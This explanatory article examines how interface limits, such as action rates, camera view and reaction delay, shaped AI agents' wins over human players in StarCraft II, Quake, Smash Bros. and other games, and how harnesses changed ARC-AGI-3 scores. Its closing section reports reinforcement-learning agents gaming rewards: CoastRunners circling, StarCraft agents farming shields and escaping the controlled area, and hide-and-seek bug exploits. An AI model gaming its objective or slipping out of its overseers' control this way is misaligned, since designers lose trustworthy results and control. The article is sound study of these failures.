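Outside combat, professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM). In combat they mostly peaked at around 200 to 350, with a few much higher values. Korzekwa found that those high values included repeated clicks and orders to train new units as well as fighting. In one example outside the main fighting, Serral, then a top player, issued about 100 commands in 10 seconds, about a third of them by holding down a key to give the same order to many units. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional exceeded 400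 to 450 APM in combat once he discounted such actions.

In its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions per minute (APM) for 5 seconds of combat 14 times, and it stayed above 500 for more than 5 seconds six times. Its lowest combat peak in any of the wins was close to 500. By contrast, one professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215, although Korzekwa may have missed a higher one. He found no needless clicking in AlphaStar's bursts and concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

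He listed weaknesses in his method. He was not an expert player, yet the central comparison depended on his judgement of what counted as combat. The software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the intervals are only 5 seconds long. His sample also depended on who answered on Reddit. This sampling problem probably doesn't favour his conclusion, since he was looking for the fastest humans and still found none who clearly matched the agent in combat.

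The software also left out camera movements. This makes the comparison of commands cleaner but hides some of MaNa's work, because he had to spend time and attention looking around and AlphaStar did not.

### The argument over what won the games

In its announcement, DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than to faster clicking, quicker reactions or a wider view of the map. As evidence, it compared two newly trained agents, one with the full view of the map and one with a camera. The camera agent was almost as strong, with a match-making rating (MMR, the game's version of Elo) above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard.

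That comparison gives some evidence about the effect of the camera but very little about the effect of speed. DeepMind describes no difference in how fast the two agents could act, so both could have owed their strength to fast control of individual units. The ratings also came from an internal leaderboard, where an advantage shared by every agent would cancel out, so they don't show how much speed helped against a human.

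The critic Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar's superhuman speed and precision had decided the games. According to Boing Boing's summary of his analysis, he also suggested that DeepMind had to raise the cap on the agent's actions because of spam-clicking, the human habit of clicking far more than necessary. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it would have picked up the habit. Under a strict cap, useless clicks would have used up most of its allowance and left little for learning to play. On this account, once DeepMind raised the cap, the agent discovered tactics that depended on using the extra actions well.

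Part of Pietikäinen's argument is well supported, since Vinyals said that the agents often spammed commands, particularly orders to move, and that imitation was a likely cause. But Pietikäinen's claim that DeepMind loosened the caps for this reason is conjecture, and Vinyals said the caps came from human data. The argument also requires the agent to spam only in some situations, because its fastest bursts would have given it no advantage if they had consisted of useless clicks. Korzekwa found that the combat bursts contained no spam, which is consistent with an agent that wastes clicks in quiet periods and uses them efficiently in battle. This finding doesn't show why the cap was so high.

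After the broadcast, MaNa said that unit control was the best part of AlphaStar's game and that the agent had won whenever the two armies were similar in size. There had been few crucial decisions, so he credited its victories to mechanics, the players' word for speed and accuracy of control. He said its greatest weakness was its reluctance to develop advanced units, which resembles the earlier ten-units example. However, MaNa had played only a few games, and an agent might also neglect advanced units because its opponents in the league rarely punished it for doing so.

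In a fight that drew particular attention, AlphaStar attacked from several directions at once with a large group of Stalkers, a basic ranged unit, and beat an army with many Immortals, a more advanced unit that normally defeats them. A commenter in an online discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that this result exposed a limit in the game's design, because the designers balanced the units for human players and the units' strengths and weaknesses change under superhuman control. If so, it is misleading to ask whether AlphaStar's strategy or its speed won the battle, since building Stalkers would have been a poor strategy for MaNa, who could not control them as well.

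Speed alone probably could not have been enough for AlphaStar to win. Earlier StarCraft programs issued thousands or tens of thousands of actions per minute, and none had come close to beating a professional. AlphaStar was far slower than those programs and much stronger, so it must have been better at something else, such as deciding what to build or when to attack. TLO said it had shown him strategies he had not thought of. But this does not show whether AlphaStar would have beaten a professional without its bursts of rapid actions.

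One commenter on the news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) questioned whether speed was an unfair advantage, suggesting that StarCraft II is more a game of mechanics than most people think. On that view, AlphaStar won at what the game actually tests, and the mistake was to treat it as a test of strategy. The commenter would have been more impressed if an agent with poor mechanics had beaten professionals through tactics alone.

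### Why AlphaStar lost in January

MaNa won the January game by repeatedly harassing AlphaStar's base with a flying transport. The agent brought its army home whenever the transport approached and sent it out again whenever the transport withdrew. MaNa used that time to build a stronger force.

DeepMind had changed more than the camera for this game, so the result may not be due only to the loss of the agent's unfair advantage. Korzekwa considered three explanations. The agent may have struggled to control a camera, it may have had too little training, or AlphaStar may always have had flaws of this kind, which MaNa had now learned to exploit.

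The agent's behaviour partly supports the camera explanation. It seemed less able than the December agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army. A camera could cause both problems, because the agent had to remember what was happening off screen. DeepMind's internal ratings suggest that the camera was only a small handicap, but those ratings came from games against other agents, which may never have harassed it as MaNa did.

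Too little training may explain the camera agent's loss to MaNa. The agent had trained for seven days, as long as the agents that beat TLO but about half as long as those that beat MaNa in December. In training games within the league, the agents that beat TLO lost 94% of the time to those that beat MaNa, a gap of nearly 480 Elo points. An agent with seven days of training might therefore have lost to MaNa even with a full view of the map.

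Korzekwa suspected these two factors mattered most, but he could not rule out a lasting flaw. An agent learns to handle only the tactics its opponents use in training, and nobody outside DeepMind could see whether any agent in the league had tried this kind of harassment. By January MaNa also had five earlier games to learn from. Silver said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents. One game can't separate these explanations, so the loss is poor evidence that the camera made the difference.

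### A slower agent on the public ladder

DeepMind then changed the interface. In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played on the game's European servers against people who had agreed that they might face it. It used anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know when they were playing it. DeepMind set the new conditions in consultation with professional players and staff of Blizzard, the game's maker. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe these conditions in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* and write that there is no "universally accepted notion of fairness" for real-time matches between people and computers.

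The new agent could issue at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds, down from 50. The two limits may count some commands differently, so the real reduction could be somewhat larger or smaller. The agent had to move a camera to see the full details of enemy units, and it could give certain orders, such as placing a building, only within the camera's view. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to a frame of the game. It also chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to react to an unexpected event between looks.

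AlphaStar still differed from human players in some ways. It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can with hotkeys. It could target points outside the camera view more accurately than a person, but points inside the view less accurately, because it chose targets from a fixed 256 by 256 grid. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these extra abilities, which they attribute to its training on human games.

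The table also compares AlphaStar's effective actions per minute with those of human players. The game provides this count, which is meant to leave out redundant commands. Each cell gives AlphaStar's figure first and the human figure second.

| Race | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
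| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar now acted slightly more often than people on average, but its fastest bursts were slower than theirs, the reverse of the December pattern. The human maximum for Zerg, 4,166 actions per minute, is about 69 a second, which no one could press individually. It probably comes from holding down a key, as Serral did, since Zerg players often give the same order to many units at once.

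The table combines fighting with everything else, and human peaks tend to fall outside combat, where precision matters less, so it does not show that the agent was slower than people in battle. Korzekwa looked informally at replays from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat. This suggests that DeepMind had addressed the main complaint, but Korzekwa did not repeat his full analysis.

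Players judged the result differently. TLO, who advised on the limits and is an author of the paper, said that the agent's control was precise but did not feel superhuman, and that playing it felt "very fair". Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players who studied the replays saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. These players already suspected the accounts because three of the accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period.

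The final agent won 61 of its 90 rated games: 25 of 30 as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. An agent could therefore reach this level without the bursts of rapid actions seen in the December matches.

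The result also counts against the strongest version of the spam-clicking hypothesis. The new agent also started from human games, yet it learned to play well under a much tighter limit. But the new limit covered only non-duplicate actions, so repeated clicks may not have counted toward it. DeepMind's change in what it counted may therefore have solved the problem that Pietikäinen described.

The ratings leave some doubt about the December victories. While checking their method, Vinyals and colleagues calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO from his 200 most recent matches. By their formula, a player with that rating would beat the new Protoss agent about 54% of the time, whereas AlphaStar had beaten TLO 5–0 in December. If speed and the full view had mattered, one would expect the new agent to be weaker, but other conditions also differed. TLO had been playing an unfamiliar race in December,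 and the new agent had to handle all three races and four maps instead of one of each.

Anonymity also helped the agent in the ladder trial, because opponents had little chance to study it and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how well the agent would hold up under repeated play. It still had weaknesses that slower clicking had not removed. Korzekwa saw suspected AlphaStar accounts trap themselves inside their own bases with badly placed buildings and stick to a failing strategy. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that the agent was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

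### OpenAI Five and Swift

Other contests between people and machines have been uneven in different ways. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, a team of agents that plays Dota 2, a video game in which each player controls a character called a hero. It defeated a team of professionals and beat 99.4% of its online opponents. Vinyals and colleagues report that those matches used a restricted set of heroes and simplified some rules, that hand-written code handled parts of play, and that no camera limited what the agents could see.

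The wider view gave OpenAI Five an advantage over its opponents during the match. The smaller pool of heroes and simpler rules applied to both sides, but they reduced how much the agent had to learn beforehand and removed situations in which a professional's broader experience would have helped. OpenAI Five also trained on hand-crafted rewards, so its play is less direct evidence of what training only to win produces. Vinyals and colleagues drew this comparison to distinguish AlphaStar from a rival laboratory's system, but the differences they list are factual.

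*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in the physical world. A system called Swift flew a racing drone against three human champions and won several races against each. Human pilots steer by video streamed from a camera on the drone. Swift had to estimate its speed and position using only onboard sensors, whereas AlphaStar received a ready-made list of units.

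Swift trained in simulation, supplemented by data from real flights. Racing a real drone gives some protection against shortcuts, because a trick that relies on an error in the simulator's physics will fail in the air. The two sides are still unequal, because a program and a pilot differ in how they sense the drone's motion and how quickly they can respond. But a race is supposed to test fast and accurate flying, so quick responses are much closer to the skill being tested than they were in AlphaStar's matches, which DeepMind had presented as a test of strategy.

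### What the replays leave open

Korzekwa ended his analysis with two possibilities: AlphaStar could plan ahead, balance priorities and develop working tactics, or a task that seemed to need these abilities did not require a high level of them. The replays fit both because they include no games in which the same agent played without its advantages.

Removing the fastest bursts of actions from a replay can't show how the game would have gone if AlphaStar had been slower. If AlphaStar had fought one battle more slowly, it might have lost units that it used in the next, and MaNa would have responded differently from then on. An agent trained with slower control might also have avoided the battle or built a different army.

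Replaying the matches with a lower cap on the trained agent's action rate would give a clearer answer, but it could be an unfair test. AlphaStar had learned to build armies that suited its speed, so a sudden cap would leave it with plans it could no longer carry out. A new agent trained under the cap from the start could learn other plans, but the result might still depend on how well training went. Vinyals recalled that early agents with very low action limits did not learn to micro at all, so a slow agent that loses may have failed to learn skills its limits still allowed.

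## Experiments that limit an agent's speed, sight or precision

To find out how much of an agent's strength comes from its speed or its view of the game, researchers can run an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system and measures the effect. In this case, they change one limit on the interface and keep the game and the training method the same. They can impose the new limit on a trained agent, or train a new agent under it so that the agent can adapt. Either way, the test opponents should stay the same, because an advantage that both sides share can cancel out.

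### AlphaStar with more and fewer actions

Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar agents under seven different action limits, each a percentage of AlphaStar's limit on the public ladder, 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds. They also simplified the training. All games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, and training stopped after 10 billion steps. They left out the full league's "exploiter" agents, which trained to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent played half its games against its current self and half against earlier versions, mostly the ones it found hardest to beat. The researchers calculated each Elo rating from 11,000 full games against a set of test opponents.

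| Action limit | Equivalent actions per minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| None | no ceiling | 1,392 |

The zero point of the scale is a bot that never acts, so an agent with no actions scores zero automatically.

Halving the limit on the agent's actions lowered its rating by only 4 points. Even at 10% of the original limit, which allows about one action every two seconds, it was rated 542 points above the game's built-in "elite" bot, which scored 603. An agent can therefore learn to play StarCraft II quite well while acting far more slowly than a person.

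Loosening the limit also made the agents weaker, which Vinyals and colleagues had not expected. The rating fell by 129 points when they doubled the limit and by 148 when they removed it. A gap of 148 points means the stronger agent wins about 70% of games by the usual Elo formula, or about 59% by the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their internal ratings.

A perfect optimiser would not have done worse with extra options, so the faster agents either learned less well or learned to beat different opponents from the ones in the test.

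Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents learned less well, possibly because they put more effort into refining micro-tactics than into learning diverse strategies, as in the earlier example of an agent with ten units of effort. Elsewhere, their paper explains how this could happen. An agent that has learned to build and control ground units well will control air units badly at first and lose more games, so training discourages their use. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build air units and use them effectively. With more actions available, the agent could keep improving its control of ground units, and the switch would be even less rewarding by comparison.

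The ratings fit this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would compare how varied the agents' strategies were under each limit. Another of the team's ablations supports the idea that discovering strategies was the hard part. An agent trained without human games reached only 149 Elo, compared with 1,540 for one that used them fully. Removing the human games lowered the rating by more than nine times as many points as removing the action limit did.

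Another possible explanation for the faster agents' worse results is the choice of opponents. The test set contained 57 agents. Seventeen had trained to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or early flying units, and the other 40 were early, weaker agents from the full league. Vinyals and colleagues do not give separate action limits for these opponents, but the full league trained under the standard limit, so the opponents probably had it too. If so, the faster agents did worse than the standard agent despite being quicker than their opponents. They had trained against equally fast copies of themselves, so they may have prepared for rapid battles that they never faced in the test, and neglected the slower or odder plans that the test opponents used.

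A test set with so many strategies also favours an agent that can handle variety. The unlimited agent might have done better against a single professional who was vulnerable to fast unit control. The experiment therefore can't show that AlphaStar's bursts of speed were useless against MaNa.

The short training schedule adds more doubt, because the faster agents might have caught up with longer training. Exploiters might also have beaten agents that relied on a narrow style before that style became entrenched. With the standard action limit, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The 11,000 games measure how strong a given agent was, but not how much the rating would change if the researchers repeated the training.

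Vinyals and colleagues also tested various action limits on their imitation-only agent after training, by having it play against itself. The standard limit of 22 actions in 5 seconds did not reduce its performance. An agent that copies people apparently has little use for more actions than that, so a higher limit matters mainly for behaviour that reinforcement learning adds later.

### What a full view of the map was worth

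AlphaStar's camera limited its view less than a screen limits a person's. The agent still received the owner, type and position of any enemy unit outside the camera view that one of its own units could see. The agent's list of units also included facts that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon a unit could attack again and which units were standing behind others.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the camera using agents that had only learned to imitate human games. The agent with the camera beat the elite bot in 87% of games, and the agent with the full view won 96%.

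The team also improved an imitation agent from 87% to 96% by training it further on 16,000 winning games by highly rated players. Giving this kind of agent a wider view produced the same improvement.

This is weaker evidence about agents trained to win. The imitation agents learned from people who used a camera, and no reward encouraged them to find new uses for a full view. An agent trained to win might have learned to fight in several places at once, which could make the advantage larger. It might also have learned to move the camera well enough to make up for most of the loss. DeepMind's earlier comparison, in which the camera agent was almost as strong, suggests something like this. The elite bot is also a weak opponent by AlphaStar's standards, and a stronger one could have made better use of events the agent missed.

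### Slower and less accurate agents in Capture the Flag

Experiments with another game suggest that fast reactions and good aim can help an agent but don't explain most of its success. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to a starting point. The map changes from game to game, so an agent can't memorise a route.

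The agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning, because that reward came just once, after thousands of actions. The team therefore let each agent assign its own values to events such as picking up a flag, and kept the sets of values that led to more wins. The agents were still optimised for winning, but they received more frequent feedback.

The agents' interface was in some respects worse than a person's. The agents received images of 84 by 84 pixels, 15 times a second, and could turn only by a few fixed amounts. They made only 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for people. At close range the agents had the advantage. They attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent appeared, on average, while people took 559 milliseconds. The agents also hit with 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for people.

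The team then made the trained agents less accurate by randomly discarding some of their tags. Without retraining them, the team measured the effect in games against scripted bots of medium skill. As accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, the agents' chance of winning rose from 90% to 100%. With accuracy similar to people's, the agents still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was about the same. Accuracy therefore seems to account for a good part of the agents' usual margin.

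Discarding tags also lengthened the time an agent took to tag an opponent successfully, and Jaderberg and colleagues used this as a rough test of reaction speed. The win rate did not change until the average time passed 375 milliseconds, and it fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds.

Even the slowest agents in the test were faster than people, who took an average of 627 milliseconds to make a successful tag after an opponent appeared. The unmodified agents took 233. The researchers couldn't slow the agents more with this method, because discarding more than 90% of the tags did not lengthen the time further. An agent that loses some of its tags also still sees and moves without delay. The unmodified agents won almost every game against these bots, so a modest loss of strength might not have shown up in the win rate.

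Some of these problems would make speed look less important than it was. The lack of retraining makes it look more important, because the agents had no chance to adapt to the limits. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore describe the results as a lower bound on what the agents could achieve with slower or less accurate tagging.

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) addressed the lack of retraining in a later experiment by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay similar to reported reaction times for video game players. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, intermediate players won 12%, and testers who looked for weaknesses in the agents won 30%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered flags more often.

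This is good evidence that the agents did not need superhuman reactions to beat these players. It also suggests that their remaining advantage came from navigation and teamwork, since capturing flags depends on these as well as on tagging. But the delayed agents may still have aimed better than people despite making a similar number of tags, because the count leaves out misses.

In the 2018 tests, two professional game testers learned to beat the original agents even though the agents kept their quick reactions and accurate aim. The testers played a fixed pair of agents on a single complex map. After six hours of practice, they won consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and coordinating to avoid them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games.

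### Human reaction times in a fighting game

Reaction speed matters much more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game in which players try to knock each other out of the arena. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) chose it for this reason in *At Human Speed*. Standard learning methods had already produced agents that could beat professionals when nothing limited the agents' reactions. Even a hand-written program, a simple tree of if-then decisions, could play almost perfectly against people in a limited setting where it could react instantly. It had learned nothing, so in that setting speed had replaced most of the skill the game normally requires.

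The game runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent without a delay can respond in about 17 milliseconds. An average person needs about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames, to respond to something they see. Firoiu and colleagues took 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, as the fastest reaction a human could plausibly have.

The delay came from a queue. Each action the agent chose went to the back of the queue, and the game carried out the action at the front. With a queue of six actions, every choice took effect six steps late. The agent could see which of its actions were still waiting.

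As the delay grew, standard agents learned more slowly and ended with less reward against the game's hardest built-in opponent. The team also tried delays of up to 333 milliseconds in six Atari games. Scores fell clearly in five, but the results for Ms. Pac-Man were less consistent.

Delay makes the task harder because the agent has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't seen yet. In Smash Bros., a character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or recovering from a hit, and the right action depends on which one it is in. A small error in predicting a character's position can also turn a hit into a miss. In principle, the agent could learn a response to every combination of current state and queued actions, but there are too many. With 30 possible actions and a queue of six, each state would have 30⁶, or 729 million, possible queues.

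Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second neural network, which predicts the state one step ahead from the current state and the first waiting action. The network then applies the next waiting action to that prediction and continues to the end of the queue. The agent chooses its new action for the final predicted state, which is roughly the one in which the action will take effect. The idea comes from research on human perception suggesting that the brain constantly anticipates the near future. This may be how people can return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions.

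When equally delayed agents trained against each other, the one that predicted to the end of its queue won by a wide margin, and one that predicted only halfway did much worse. Against the game's built-in computer opponent, predicting worked slightly worse than not predicting, because that opponent is easy to exploit without prediction and the extra network slowed training.

The team then tested the agents against "Professor Pro", the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the agent without prediction lost all six games. An agent with prediction won three and lost five, although it had trained for three days instead of seven. After another week of training with a delay of 233 milliseconds, it won two and lost five.

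Agents with human-like reaction times kept much of their strength, but not enough to beat a top professional. The sample is small, and even if the agents with and without prediction had been equally good at the 200-millisecond delay, there was about a 15% chance that all three wins would go to the one with prediction. Games between agents showed a much clearer difference, so they are better evidence that prediction helped.

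The delay left the agents' other advantages in place. They could act 30 times a second, or 1,800 times a minute, while Firoiu and colleagues note that even top StarCraft players rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. They also received exact information about the game instead of an image of the screen. Their reward included damage as well as knockouts, so they were not trained only to win.

Firoiu and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn better if it could choose not to act, because with fewer actions it is easier to tell which led to a reward. If so, AlphaStar's rating may have fallen under a looser action limit because the extra actions made learning harder in general, rather than because they drew effort towards micro-tactics.

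### When a new interface makes a new problem

In the Smash Bros. experiment, an agent without a delay could wait for an opponent to move and respond almost at once, but the delay forced it to anticipate the opponent's moves. David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, argues more generally in his 2020 master's thesis that changing how a player interacts with a game can turn it into a different problem. Researchers study games, he writes, because people have found the problems in them interesting.

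Choi's main example is chess. A program with unlimited time can rely largely on brute-force search. With a microsecond for each move, it has almost no time to plan, so the challenge is to write very efficient code. Only a time limit between these extremes tests anything like what makes chess interesting to people. Choi also warns about giving a program information that experts have prepared for it. This may improve its play, but it makes the method harder to use in fields where nobody has done that preparation.

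On this view, researchers limit an agent partly to be fair to the human opponent and partly to learn something they can apply elsewhere. Choi concludes that an interface should be human-like, capture the game's complexity and suit the way neural networks learn.

These aims can conflict. A network can use a structured list of units much more easily than the image on a screen, but the list contains facts that a person would have to remember or infer. AlphaStar's designers used the list and added a camera and an action limit, but another team could reasonably have chosen differently. Canaan and colleagues conclude that there is no completely fair way to compare people and programs at a game.

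Choi's argument is strongest when researchers present a victory as evidence of planning or some other ability, and weakest in practical work, where high speed is often welcome.

### One language model, two harnesses

An interface can also change how much a system remembers. The software around a language model, called its harness, determines which tools the model has and what information it keeps from one step to the next. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

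ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, calls these the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that with the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

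The harness had a larger effect than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. When the same game was solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter run used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text a model processes) and was about 3.66 times as fast.

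OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes turning on settings that retain the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also show a large gap between the harnesses.

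Both comparisons changed two features at once, so they don't show how much each one contributed. They also don't show that either model looked for an advantage, because people built the harnesses and chose the settings. The gap does show how much an interface can change a result even when the model stays the same.

Choi's question about what a test is meant to measure applies here too. A person who plays an unfamiliar game can remember earlier attempts and the reasoning behind them, so the Provider Adapter could be seen as removing a handicap. But if the aim is to compare models from different companies, a common harness has the advantage of testing them all under the same conditions. Comparing scores from different harnesses can be seriously misleading. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness,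 on which Astra scored 62.7%.

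## Simulated agents with flawed rewards or weak opponents

A flawed reward can cause unintended behavior even when an agent's interface is fair. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

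The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It turned in a wide circle, timed to hit each target as it reappeared, and repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

The CoastRunners boat therefore differs from the robot arm that flipped its brick. Flipping probably earned less than stacking, so a better learner would have had a reason to switch to stacking. The boat earned more by circling than by finishing the race, and better learning would only have made its circling more efficient.

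Krakovna and colleagues, in a 2020 DeepMind article, treat the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a partial reward that guides an agent towards a final goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s' earns γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on future reward. Suppose Φ is the percentage of the course the boat has covered and γ is 1. A boat that goes from 30% to 40% earns 10 points and loses them if it circles back to 30%, so a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave the boat points on every circle because the game didn't take any away when the boat circled back.

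The agent's circling depended on the layout of the course as well as the scoring. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. A designer who read only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem.

### A correct reward in a weak environment

Fixing the reward does not help if the environment allows another way around the task. Dharna and colleagues collected two accounts of this from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers gave the agents partial rewards for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Protoss shields recharge, so the agents learned to leave damaged enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and hit them again.

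In StarCraft experiments without partial rewards, the agents' reward rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that when the team looked at the behaviour, they found the agents had learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the units. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

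The shield trick earned reward without winning. But leaving the area did help the agents' side win, so a more accurate measure of winning would not have exposed that tactic.

### Opponents with a blind spot

An opponent can also be the weak part of the environment. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents to play the fighting game using Q-learning and actor-critic methods. Agents gained 1 point for knocking out an opponent and lost 1 for being knocked out, with a small adjustment for damage. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action will bring and favours the actions with the highest estimates. Actor-critic methods, a form of policy gradient, adjust the probability of each action directly.

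Both methods beat the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting, and they reached similar average rewards within a day. The actor-critic agents attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The Q-learners consistently learned to move to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a sequence of two attacks. The first attack hit them, which slightly reduced their reward, but the second missed and carried the opponent to its death, which gave them a full point.

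Both methods used the same reward and opponent, so the difference must have come from how the agents learned. Luck is an unlikely explanation because repeated runs of each method varied little. Training to win does not always lead to shortcuts, since one of the two methods settled every time on conventional fighting, which earned about as much as the trick.

Firoiu and colleagues write that agents trained on the built-in opponent would not challenge even low-level competitive players. An actor-critic agent that trained for two weeks against earlier copies of itself did far better, scoring 65 knockouts and suffering 36 against ten ranked professionals. But one player discovered that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that the agent had never faced this tactic because it had trained only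 against older versions of itself. Its blind spot was similar to the one the Q-learners had exploited.

*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) measured how badly this kind of success transfers. The researchers trained agents to play the character Ryu in Street Fighter II against a built-in bot that also played Ryu. The reward depended on damage dealt and taken as well as the result. The researchers varied how often an agent could choose a new action. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent that decides every 60 frames commits to each choice for a second.

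The table shows how often five of the agents won. The last column averages their results against 11 characters they had not met in training.

| Frames between decisions | Wins against Ryu | Wins against new characters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 11% |
| 16 | 100% | 7% |
| 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |

In this game, slow agents beat fast ones. Nguyen and colleagues had expected quick responses to matter, but agents allowed to choose their own timing also tended to choose long intervals, whether or not the opponent was close or their own health was low. One such agent, which they examined in detail, repeated the same few actions, and the bots appear to be vulnerable to this repetition.

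Long intervals make a repetitive strategy easier to learn. In a minute of play, an agent that decides every 4 frames makes 900 choices, and one that decides every 60 frames makes 60. With fewer choices, it is easier to work out which of them led to a reward, and a random choice of one move lasts long enough to show whether it works. (If the 10 million steps of training count decisions, the slower agents also saw much more of the game.)

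Some of the new characters were harder opponents than Ryu, but this can't explain all of the losses. Guile is the easiest of them, yet none of the four agents with fixed timing won more than 10% of its games against him. Nguyen and colleagues found that an agent trained from scratch against any one character could reach a 100% win rate against it, so each bot seems to have a different weakness. When the researchers moved an agent from one opponent to the next, the special move it used most changed.

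The agent with random timing transferred best, possibly because a trick that depends on exact timing fails when the timing varies. Nguyen and colleagues played only 20 games against each new character and offer these figures as a rough impression.

### Errors in the simulated world

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Dharna and colleagues describe how the play developed.

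Early versions of the hide-and-seek playground had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then used blocks to barricade themselves into rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

Later the seekers began to "surf" by climbing from a ramp onto a box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could push itself along. The hiders also found a bug. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the wall and out of the play area, where the seekers could no longer use it.

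The researchers were pleased with the ramps and barricades and regarded the surfing as an exploit, but the agents were rewarded for all three because each helped a team win. Competition probably made the agents more likely to discover the bugs, because whenever one team found a good strategy, the other gained from any way to defeat it.

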